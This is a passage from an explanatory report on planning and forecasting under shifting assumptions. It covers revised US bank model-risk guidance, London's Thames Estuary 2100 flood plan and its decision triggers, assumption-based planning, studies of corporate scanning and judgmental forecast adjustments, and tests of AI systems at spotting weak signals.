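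The pandemic years also make the unemployment rule harder to re-estimate. An analyst who uses data from both recessions gets about half a point of losses for each point of unemployment, the average of about one in the first recession and about zero in the second. In a future recession without large government payments, she would then expect a four-point rise in unemployment to add two points of losses instead of four. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 avoids this, but assumes that the government won't help again. PJM added separate variables for the pandemic to its electricity model for a similar reason. A default model could instead use household income, including benefits, which rose in April 2020 when unemployment peaked.

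Credit scores that rose during the pandemic may have misled lenders later. In 2024 banks wrote off about 4.5 per cent of card lending, more than in 2019, although unemployment was only about 4 per cent. Higher prices and interest rates also contributed.

### The guidance of April 2026

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the three regulators say banks should still watch for changes in products, clients and market conditions, and may respond with overlays, adjustments or a new model. The regulators changed how much they ask for and which banks they ask it of.

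| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| How often to review | At least yearly | Depends on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and the data available |
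| If a bank departs from it | Not formally binding, but written in terms of what supervisors expect | No criticism from supervisors for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Did not yet exist in today's form | Left out as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

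How much effort a bank should put into a model now depends on the model's materiality, which the regulators define by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which the bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is used for, so one needed to meet a legal requirement ranks above one that forecasts calls to the help line. For a model of low materiality, it may be enough to list it, track its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

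Under the new text, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook its examiners had used and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

### For and against the change

Cost is the clearest argument for the change. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that one of a model's assumptions has failed. If an unnoticed failure in a mortgage model would cost $5 million, a yearly review saves $500,000 on average. If the same failure in a model of help-line calls would cost $50,000, the review saves $5,000, a quarter of its cost. If a rule requires staff to review both models equally often, they often have less time for the mortgage model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell expects the burden of compliance to fall under the revised guidance (*Federal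 Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Banks had also complained of uncertainty. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that examiners often judged AI under guidance older than the technology, which made it harder for banks to innovate. He welcomed the decision to leave generative and agentic AI out of the revised guidance.

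Critics think the regulators removed too much. On the Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds*, Tom Fox and Matt Kelly call the new language thin and contrast its 12 pages with 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance. The 2011 guidance was 21 pages, so their total must include other documents. Their stronger objection is that managers now decide for themselves which models matter and how closely to watch them. Like Zillow's buyers in the spring of 2021, managers may see no reason to question a model while it makes them money.

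The events of 2020 are another reason for caution about ranking models one at a time. Default models for credit cards, car loans and mortgages all used unemployment as an input, so when the usual link between unemployment and defaults broke, it affected all of them together. The regulators advise banks to consider shared assumptions but leave the method to each bank. Dropping the yearly minimum matters most for slow drift in models that nobody considers important.

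The columnist in American Banker accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly but objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. The columnist adds that SR 11-7 had the full weight of a supervisory expectation, whatever its label, and cites *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The columnist reads too much into the decision. It found only that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review and overturn new rules.

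Guidance has little effect if examiners don't press banks to follow it. In 2022, while SR 11-7 was in force, a model at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank by more than its own limits allowed. Managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, and the breach disappeared, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse in March 2023. The statement that departures from the guidance won't bring criticism may matter more than the missing pages. Because of the growing risks from AI, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state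 attorneys general want Congress to reverse the regulators' direction on agentic AI.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests ranking systems by the harm they could do rather than by how advanced they are. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

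The advice on monitoring also differs from that for default models. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may need to watch for rare, harmful events as well as average performance, and to change how often they check a model that its supplier continuously updates. A program that handles 100,000 payments a day and gets 99.99 per cent of them right still makes ten mistakes a day, and one of those could cost more than the other nine combined. The framework is addressed only to the OCC's own examiners and sets no requirements for banks. In April the three regulators had said they would soon ask for comments on how banks use AI.

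## London's flood defences: a plan with its triggers written in

Replacing London's main flood defence could take thirty years, whereas a bank can usually replace a faulty loan-default model within a year or two. After a storm flooded the east coast of England in 1953, planners took until the late 1960s to choose a site for the Thames Barrier, at Woolwich in east London. Work began in 1974, and the barrier went into service in 1982. The BBC's *London's Thames Barrier marks 40th anniversary* puts the wait at 30 years.

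The barrier's gates normally stay open. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, closes them when it expects an unusually high tide or a storm tide, in which a storm over the North Sea pushes extra water up the estuary. Upstream of the barrier, river walls only have to hold back everyday high tides. Downstream, the walls are higher because the barrier doesn't protect the land behind them. About 1.42 million people live behind these defences, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

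The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the government approved in 2012, starts from a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but can adapt to rises of up to 2.7 metres. It allows for this range because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise later this century, which depends on future emissions and on the Antarctic ice sheet. If engineers built only for the most likely figure and it was too low, London would need another barrier decades early, and if it was too high, taxpayers would have paid billions for height they didn't need.

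### A choice put off

The plan sets out several possible sequences of works, called adaptive pathways. All of them begin with maintaining the walls and then raising them, so the Environment Agency doesn't yet have to choose what to do about the barrier. In 2012 it favoured two options, upgrading the barrier at Woolwich or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options. Four have very similar costs and benefits: the original two, a new barrier at Gravesend Reach, and an upgrade at Woolwich combined with marshes to store floodwater. The other three add a second set of gates and locks for ships. They cost too much to justify at present, but the Agency expects London to need such a barrier by 2120 whatever it chooses now.

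Waiting also saves money. If savings earn 3 per cent a year above inflation, delaying £20 billion of spending by ten years is worth about £5 billion. The delay also gives the Agency time to learn more about the sea.

The Agency has set the heights that the defences must reach at each stage. If the sea rises faster than expected, those heights stay the same but the deadlines are brought forward to earlier dates.

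To decide when to move them, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barrier, people and property, erosion, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flooding. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

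### From a rate to a date

The central calculation is short:

latest date to decide = this year + (room left ÷ yearly rise in sea level) − lead time

Take an invented barrier that gives enough protection until the sea has risen 400 mm above its level in 2020.

| Yearly rise | Barrier becomes too low | Latest decision if a new one takes 20 years | Latest decision if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
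| 5 mm | 2100 | 2080 | 2070 |
| 8 mm | 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 10 mm | 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |

If the sea level rises by 10 mm a year instead of 8, the decision has to be made ten years earlier. The same is true if planners find that the work will take ten years longer, even if the sea level rises as expected.

The walls upstream have a different threshold, based on how often the barrier closes. The Agency needs time between closures to maintain the gates, so it wants to average no more than 50 closures a year. As the sea rises, more everyday tides threaten to overtop the walls, and staff have to close the gates more often. Higher walls would let the gates stay open during those tides.

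The number of closures doesn't rise in proportion to sea level. London has about 705 high tides a year. Suppose that their heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 mm, and that the highest five a year now require a closure.

| Further rise in sea level | Closures a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 100 mm | 10 |
| 200 mm | 18 |
| 300 mm | 31 |
| 400 mm | 51 |

The first 100 mm of sea level rise adds five closures a year, and the last 100 mm adds twenty. Raising the walls by 500 mm at that point would cut closures from 51 a year to two or three.

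Better tide forecasts also delay reaching the threshold. Staff have to order a closure before the tide arrives, so they leave a margin in case the forecast is too low. In the example, an extra 100 mm of margin adds as many closures as 100 mm of sea-level rise, which would take more than twelve years at 8 mm a year. The plan's closure projections rely on forecasts being within 0.2 metres of the actual tide by 2040. If forecasts are less accurate than that, the Agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

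### What the first two reviews found

The first review came in 2016. The Environment Agency's summary of it, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), concluded that the plan's dates were still right. The ten-year review has the same title.

| Indicator | Limit or target | 2016 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level at Southend, near the estuary's mouth | The projected rise | 4.5 mm a year from 1999 to 2014 | 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018 |
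| Barrier closures | Average of 50 a year | No trend | No significant trend |
| Tide forecasts | Within 0.2 m for every high tide by 2040 | Improving, but not accurate enough | Accurate enough for almost all tides |
| Defences in the required condition | 97 per cent in 2016, 98 per cent in 2021 | 98 per cent | 97.5 per cent |

The sea-level figures cover different years, so they don't show that the rise slowed down. The average since 1911 is only 1.4 mm a year, which suggests that the rise has sped up.

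The limit has to apply to an average because the number of closures varies widely from year to year. In the year from mid-2013 the Agency closed the barrier 50 times, mainly because heavy rain had swollen the Thames. That would have set off a trigger based on single years, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures, and most had five or fewer.

One indicator, the share of defences in the required condition, missed its target by falling below 98 per cent. The Agency thinks that ageing and climate change are wearing the defences out faster than it had allowed for. It maintains only 12 per cent of them, or 39 per cent by length, and has to persuade other owners to repair the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets it maintain a neglected wall and charge the owner, but outside the area the law covers, it can only ask the owner to do the work.

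### What changed in 2023, and why

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the first full revision of the plan.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 | |
| Decide the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Raise the upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 | New climate projections and a new model of closures |
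| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 | |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 | Probably the same as for 2050 |

The Agency moved the upstream date because of what it expected to happen. No indicator had reached a limit that forced any of these changes. In its review, the Agency had adopted the highest sea-level scenario in the 2018 national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. When it announced the update, it credited better climate models for the 2050 date.

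A new model of closures also contributed. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes how the model simulates many possible futures, with varying tides, storm surges and forecast accuracy, and counts the closures in each. Tides get higher and lower over cycles of several years. The longest cycle lasts 18.6 years and comes from the changing tilt of the Moon's orbit. At the top of a cycle, closures can pass 50 a year well before a smooth projection predicts.

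Measurements did affect the plan indirectly. When the Agency re-estimated present water levels from tide records, it found that ordinary high tides were higher than the plan had assumed and that rare storm tides were lower. It therefore expected to raise the upstream walls sooner and thought it might be able to raise the downstream ones later, but the downstream date stayed at 2040.

The date for the decision on the barrier changed for a different reason. The Agency still expects the present barrier to be high enough until 2070, but it now allows 30 years instead of 20 to plan and build a replacement. The present barrier took 30 years, so the Agency could have used that figure in 2012. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. To finish the walls by 2040, owners have to start planning no later than 2025 to 2030, rather than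 in 2035, and earlier still if construction takes more than a few months.

### The warning of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month, the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. News accounts don't link the officials' estimate to the review.

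The officials gave wear as the reason. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that the gates are closing more often than the Agency had anticipated and that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. Allowing the full 30 years puts the latest decision date between 2020 and 2030, so the decision could already be overdue. Under the published plan, the Agency will reassess the options by 2030 and decide by 2040. The estimated cost has also risen. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, quotes an estimate of at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

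In the plan, 2070 is when the barrier will be too low for storm tides. The barrier will also wear out, and London will need a replacement by whichever date comes first.

Published counts show only a small increase in closures so far. The barrier was approaching its 200th closure in February 2021 and had reached 221 by its anniversary in 2024. That is roughly seven a year, compared with about five before. The Financial Times reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. Sea-level rise alone could hardly cause such a jump in nine years. River floods and the 18.6-year tidal cycle, which should next peak around 2034, could add to it. If 50 is the figure for the worst years and not an average, the plan's limit would still be some way off.

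The two deadlines are also linked. Carbon Brief explains that raising the walls upriver would let the Agency close the barrier less often and so use it for longer. But some officials doubt that the upstream works are feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. If the walls aren't ready by 2050, closures will keep increasing and the barrier will wear out sooner.

### Assumption-based planning

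James Dewar and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out a general method for plans of this kind in *Assumption-Based Planning* in 1993, after working on long-range plans for the US Army. They start with a finished plan and look for the assumptions that could bring it down. The method has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including the ones nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime.
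3. For each, choose signposts, which are events or values that would show the assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The second step keeps the list short by selecting only assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. One such assumption in London's plan is that the gates will be able to turn. The plan also assumes that the Thames will keep flowing into the North Sea, which is load-bearing but not vulnerable. A projection of passenger numbers on river boats could easily be wrong, but the plan would still work.

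A signpost does the same job as an indicator and its trigger in the coat chain's table of assumptions. Unlike the chain's responses, shaping and hedging actions can begin before any signpost has moved. The Environment Agency calls its own approach adaptive pathways, but many of its measures fit Dewar's categories.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier closes no more than 50 times a year on average | Closures each year | Stop closing it for river floods by 2035 | Prepare to raise the upstream walls earlier |
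| Forecasts are within 0.2 m for every high tide by 2040 | Share of tides predicted that closely | Improve the forecasting models | Simulate closures without the improvement and plan for the result |
| Owners raise their walls in time | Councils with a riverside strategy by 2030 | Build higher walls into riverside redevelopment | Use the 1879 law in London |
| The present barrier is good enough until 2070 | Sea level and wear on the gates | Maintain and upgrade the machinery | Reserve land for a new barrier at more than one site |

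Shaping actions can hurt people who didn't choose them. Engineers designed the barrier for tides, but the Environment Agency now also closes it to protect parts of west London from river floods, according to its *West London Communities Information Page*. Ending those closures would help preserve the barrier for its main purpose but raise flood risk in those areas, so the Agency has to find other ways to protect them.

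Assumption-based planning and pathways work well together. Pathways give the order of the works and the dates by which to choose between them, which assumption-based planning doesn't. But a planner who draws pathways may overlook a failure that isn't on the map, such as gates that wear out while they are still high enough.

### When the trend shows too late

A plan like London's can fail even if everybody watches the right indicator, because a slow trend can stay hidden in noisy data until the decision date has passed. Average sea level at one place goes up and down by a few centimetres from year to year with the wind and air pressure. If those ups and downs have a standard deviation of 25 mm and are independent, an analyst who fits a straight line to n years of data can be confident of its slope only to within about

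2 × 25 × √(12 ÷ n³) mm a year

The margin of error on the trend is about 5.5 mm a year with ten years of data and 1.9 mm with twenty. The 2016 review's figure of 4.5 mm a year came from 16 years of data, so with this much noise the actual rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 7 mm a year.

The invented barrier has 400 mm of room and a lead time of 30 years. Its planners expect the sea to rise 5 mm a year, so they think they can wait until 2070 to decide. In 2020 the sea begins to rise faster.

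| Actual yearly rise | Real deadline for the decision | Year the data rule out 5 mm a year | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | 2047 | 2040 | 7 years |
| 8 mm | 2040 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 10 mm | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year late |
| 12 mm | 2023 | 2029 | 6 years late |

A faster rise is easier to detect, but it brings the deadline closer more quickly than the evidence builds up, so planners are late when lateness is most dangerous. Reviewing the plan only every five years adds to the delay, since a change that became clear in 2031 would not be considered until the 2035 review.

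Researchers can detect a rise sooner by allowing for weather and known tidal cycles, which removes part of the noise. The University of Southampton extracted the long-term trend from the Thames tide gauges for the 2021 review. If researchers halved the noise in the example, they would detect the 10 mm rise in 2027, three years before the deadline, and the 12 mm rise in 2026, still three years too late.

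Better data processing can't detect a change that hasn't started. If the sea at Southend rose by about 100 mm between 1990 and 2018, a total rise of 1.15 metres by 2100 would require an average of about 13 mm a year after 2018, more than three times the earlier rate. The Agency found that the observed rate was close to both the highest scenario and the original plan's projection, because the two differ little in the early decades. Planners can't yet tell from the tide gauge which of the two the sea will follow.

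They therefore have to act partly on projections, as the Agency did in 2023, and accept some false alarms. A Met Office and University of Bristol study in July 2026 projected a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). That is far below the Agency's figure, although the Agency measures from 1990 and plans for the highest scenario. If the lower range is right, London may raise its upstream walls 15 years before it needs to. At 3 per cent a year, that wastes about £360 million for every £1 billion of work, which few people would call too much to pay for protection against a faster rise. The study also considered ice sheets collapsing, which could raise the sea by more than 15 metres by 2300.

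Planners can also shorten the lead time by doing the slow, cheap part early. Suppose that planning and approval for a £20 billion barrier take ten years and cost £500 million, and that building takes another twenty. Starting the planning ten years early costs about £170 million in interest, less than 1 per cent of the total. After approval, the decision to commit the other £19.5 billion can wait until twenty years before the barrier is needed. In the example, that moves the deadline for a 10 mm rise from 2030 to 2040, nine years after the rise shows up in the data. Some of the early work could be wasted if the design becomes outdated or the permission lapses.

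The Agency has begun to prepare in this way. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas where a new barrier might go, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. It needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and it aims to have the land ready for 2050. That would leave twenty years to build a barrier that opens in 2070. If the officials are right that London may need one by 2060, the land has to be ready by 2040.

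## Does scanning improve forecasts and results?

To find out whether scanning helps, researchers compare many organisations or analyse thousands of forecasts, because they can't run a single plan, such as London's flood plan, both with and without its ten indicators. Companies that scan more tend to earn more, but it is hard to show that scanning is the reason. The evidence on forecasts is stronger, but less favourable to managers.

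### Companies that scan and companies that profit

In *Chief executive scanning, environmental characteristics, and company performance*, Daft, Sormunen and Parks (1988) asked the chief executives of 50 manufacturers how uncertain they found six parts of their environment and how they kept up with each. Customers, competitors and the economy worried them more than technology, regulation and social change. The more uncertain a part seemed, the more often they scanned it and the more they relied on personal contacts. Chief executives of companies with a higher return on assets scanned more often and more widely as uncertainty rose.

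Other studies also link scanning to better results. Choo describes one in which 28 American companies that scanned had higher share prices relative to earnings from 1975 to 1980 than 22 that didn't. In another, of more than 600 American hospitals, those with more sophisticated scanning filled more of their beds. In 1977, Danny Miller and Peter Friesen sorted 81 case studies of thriving and failing businesses and found that intelligence work, which included scanning, separated the two groups better than any other factor. But the writer of a case study usually knows whether the business failed, so the hindsight problem that Wohlstetter found in accounts of Pearl Harbor applies here too.

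Profitable companies may also scan more because they can afford to. Choo lists spare resources among the likely causes of active scanning, and Robinson's *An Exploration of External Environmental Scanning and the Strategy Process* (2015) found in seven British case studies that a company's size strongly affected how widely and formally it scanned. A study that measures scanning and profit at the same time can't show which came first. Daft's result is slightly harder to explain by money alone, because the successful executives responded more to uncertainty and didn't just scan more of everything. But the chief executive of a company with no cash worries also has more time to respond.

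The amount of scanning may be the wrong thing to count. *Chief executive scanning emphases, environmental dynamism, and manufacturing firm performance*, a survey of 105 manufacturers, argues that high-performing chief executives shift their attention between outside and inside matters according to how fast the environment is changing.

### Measuring foresight seven years early

In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) set out to measure foresight before profits. In autumn 2008 they surveyed large European companies about their foresight, meaning how they notice outside changes, interpret them and try out responses. They then looked up the companies' 2015 profits.

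Rohrbeck and Kum rated each company from 1 to 4 on how much foresight it needed and how much it had, rather than assuming that more is better. Suppose the coat chain scores 4 for noticing changes, 3 for interpreting them and 1 for trying out responses. Its foresight is at level 1, because the lowest score counts. If its environment scores 2 for complexity and 3 for volatility, it needs level 3, because the higher score counts. The chain is two levels short, which puts it "in danger" despite its excellent scanning.

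| Group | Foresight compared with need | Share of firms in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 36% | 16% |
| Neurotic | More than needed | 16% | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | 48%, with the next group | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | | About 9% |

The average for all the companies was 12 per cent. Vigilant companies made up 63 per cent of the companies that led their industries on profit in 2015 and 24 per cent of those at the bottom. The market value of the listed vigilant companies grew by 75 per cent over the seven years, compared with 25 per cent for the whole sample.

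The differences are large, but the sample is small. Of 467 companies invited, 135 took part, 83 gave usable answers, 70 had profit figures for 2015 and 42 were listed. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any gap above 15 per cent as significant and didn't work out how often chance would produce one. If the leading and trailing groups had about 14 companies each (a fifth of 70), chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more about four times in ten, and the 39-point gap between 63 and 24 per cent only about once in 25.

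Rohrbeck and Kum found that industry leaders were less well prepared in 2008 than laggards, so the vigilant companies weren't simply the rich ones. But a company at the bottom of its industry in the year of a financial crisis can only stay there or rise, and many such companies recover whatever they do. Some of the vigilant companies' progress after 2008 therefore reflects where they started. Recovery alone would only have returned them to the average, though, and they finished above it.

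### The companies that dropped out

Thirteen of the 83 companies have no profit figure for 2015. Rohrbeck and Kum say only that they couldn't get data on the entire sample. A company has no profits to look up if it went bankrupt or if a rival bought it, perhaps for a very good price.

In one test, they tracked whether companies rose or fell within their industry. They report that 5 per cent of the vigilant ones fell, which was one company, so the test covered 20 vigilant companies, although about 30 of the original 83 were vigilant. If the 16 per cent average also comes from those 20, the group's advantage would disappear if the other ten earned 4 per cent on average, because (20 × 16 + 10 × 4) ÷ 30 = 12. Nobody outside the study knows what they earned. Including the missing companies could equally strengthen the result, if most of the unprepared ones went bust.

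A better study would follow every company that answered the 2008 survey, recording a bankruptcy as a loss and a takeover at the price the owners received. Rohrbeck and Kum want future studies to use larger samples and control for past performance and research spending. Even with these changes, a study using their measure couldn't isolate the effect of scanning, because the measure combines scanning with interpretation and action.

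### When managers adjust a forecast

Research on sales forecasts has a clearer outcome to measure, because each forecast can soon be compared with actual sales. In many companies, software produces a forecast for each product, and planners then adjust it for things the software has missed, such as a promotion or a rival's price cut. These adjustments are a rough test of whether outside information helps.

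Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, along with the sales that followed. Judgmental adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, had described the four companies for managers: a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products, a pharmaceutical company and a national retailer, all based in Britain. The companies adjusted 75 per cent of their forecasts on average. The food manufacturer adjusted 91 per cent, and the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on review meetings.

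Outside the retailer, all this work cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Averages hide a great deal here:

- Large adjustments tended to help. Planners risk embarrassment if a big change goes wrong, so they usually make one only when they have reliable information.
- Small adjustments made little difference and often did harm. Some planners seemed to tweak a number just to show that they had looked at it.
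- Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. Planners were realistic about bad news but too hopeful about promotions and price cuts, perhaps because colleagues in sales were enthusiastic.

In more than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies, planners raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments would have raised the gain from 3.6 points to over 20.

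The error measure may account for part of that. A percentage error divides the miss by actual sales, so for a given forecast, being too high looks worse than being too low by the same amount. Suppose the coat chain sells 50 coats of one style in half the weeks and 150 in the others.

| Forecast each week | Average miss | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coats | 50 coats | 67% |
| 75 coats | 50 coats | 50% |
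| 50 coats | 50 coats | 33% |

A planner who cut the forecast from 100 to 50 for no reason would halve the percentage error without getting any closer to actual sales. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) warn in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures can lead to false conclusions about adjustments. But the choice of measure can't explain the adjustments in the wrong direction, so the optimism is real even if 20 points overstates the harm it does.

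Upward adjustments more than doubled the retailer's average error, from 32 to 65 per cent. The planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough for all but the busiest weeks and calling that number a forecast. Their aim was sensible, but nobody had defined it, so another manager could easily have mistaken a planner's 550 units for expected sales when the software expected 500.

### What prompts the adjustments

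Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, repeated the exercise on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Again, large downward adjustments did best and upward ones were more likely to do harm. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

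The last forecast error probably prompts some adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin mention in a conference abstract that a large error can do this, as can optimism. A planner who raises the next forecast because the last one was too low is making the same kind of correction as Zillow did in 2021, without any outside signal. In the four companies, planners also found explanations for almost every bump in a sales graph, including random ones. Some fitted their software to only the latest six months of sales because they thought, without testing it, that older data no longer applied.

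Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment and reviewing that reason after a large error. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69 per cent said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. In the 2025 study, a simple procedure that removed the usual bias from the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate.

### Small steps and frequent ones

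Political forecasters have no software forecast to adjust, so their record is more direct evidence of how people use news. An American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 volunteers from the winning team, who gave probabilities on 481 questions and could change them at any time.

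The tournament judged forecasts by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a probability of 80 per cent to the outcome that happened scores 0.08, and one who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.5. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and used them to predict the person's scores on the other half, so that luck on a question couldn't influence both the habits and the scores. The table compares forecasters one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit, with the other habits held equal.

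| Habit | Low | Score | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeated the last forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters changed their forecasts often and in small steps. The difference between scores of 0.33 and 0.39 is like always giving the right answer a probability of 59 per cent instead of 56. That is useful over hundreds of questions but too small to notice on one.

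Frequent updates and small updates seem to help for different reasons. Forecasters who updated in small steps were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than the rest but became more accurate than them as the question went on. They also opened more news links and other information, so they are the closest match in this research to successful scanners.

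A forecaster can't get the same benefit by shrinking every change. Atanasov and colleagues replayed the forecasts with all changes up to 30 per cent smaller or larger. The actual sizes were close to the best ones, and making the changes 20 to 30 per cent larger improved the final scores by only 0.3 per cent. Organisers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour's course on base rates, combining sources and updating, which made their forecasts 8 to 10 per cent more accurate. Some of the researchers reported in Scientific American that trained forecasters also began to update more often and in smaller steps, although the course was not designed to produce that habit.

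Frequent small revisions make sense when each follows from evidence. The tournament forecasters revised their own estimates as news arrived, and a 5-point change reflected a small piece of news. The finding that small adjustments to sales forecasts are a waste of time doesn't contradict this, because a planner who changes a statistical forecast from 500 to 510 often has no news to add. If the only reason for a revision is that a meeting is due, the planner should leave the forecast alone.

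Tournament questions also resolved clearly, with a median length of 81 days, whereas there is no fixed date for finding out whether parents have lost interest in new coats.

### Scanning by machine

Language models can read far more than any team of scanners, so it matters whether they can tell important weak signals from unimportant ones. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BackTrend* on artificial intelligence research, where later publications show which early ideas caught on.

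They took 25 topics that had become established by 2024, such as large language models, and searched papers from 2019 onwards for narrower ideas that were rare at first and then grew more common. An idea qualified only if its share of the topic's papers in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Two researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed and judged 66 of them, across 18 of the topics, to be true weak signals. One candidate was letting a language model look up documents before it answers.

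Seven AI systems then received each topic and had to name the weak signals using only evidence up to the end of 2023. Three were language models working from memory, two were language models given relevant papers, and two were agents that searched the literature. Each had to give at least ten answers, ranked by confidence, separately for new problems and for new methods.

The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of answers that were right) with recall (the share of true signals found):

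F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best system, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 per cent. These scores are low partly because most lists of true signals had only one or two entries. A system that gave ten answers and found every signal would still have averaged only about 33 per cent. The share of true signals that appeared among a system's top ten answers is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 8.4 to 18.5 per cent.

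Some of the answers marked wrong may have been good ones. Two judges who hadn't seen the official list reviewed 100 of them, and one considered 57 to be plausible weak signals, the other 49. But the task was easier than real scanning in one important way, because the systems were given the topics that would succeed. The models working from memory had also been trained on text from after 2023, and could only be told to ignore it. Newer models than these seven are now available and may do better.

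Zhou and colleagues didn't test human experts, and they left out older methods that count keywords and citations because the output of those methods doesn't fit the task. The test therefore doesn't show whether 18.5 per cent is better or worse than a good librarian would manage. The missing comparison matters because Flu Trends also looked impressive until Lazer compared it with the CDC's old figures.

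More searching helped the agents only up to a point. One agent's top ten included 6.6 per cent of the signals without searching, 18.2 per cent with up to eight rounds of searches, and 10.4 per cent with no limit on rounds.

Public health agencies have a more urgent use for such tools. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, review what AI could do at each stage of scanning, from choosing sources to reporting. They expect it to be useful for spotting anomalies in large datasets and summarising publications, but of little use for deciding what matters to an agency. People also have to check its output for errors and fabrications. In April 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot for types of weak signal that might warn of an outbreak. The answer listed fever cases in emergency departments, social media posts, mosquito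 activity and bird deaths. When they asked what might predict the spread of a disease beyond the first outbreak, they got practically the same answer.

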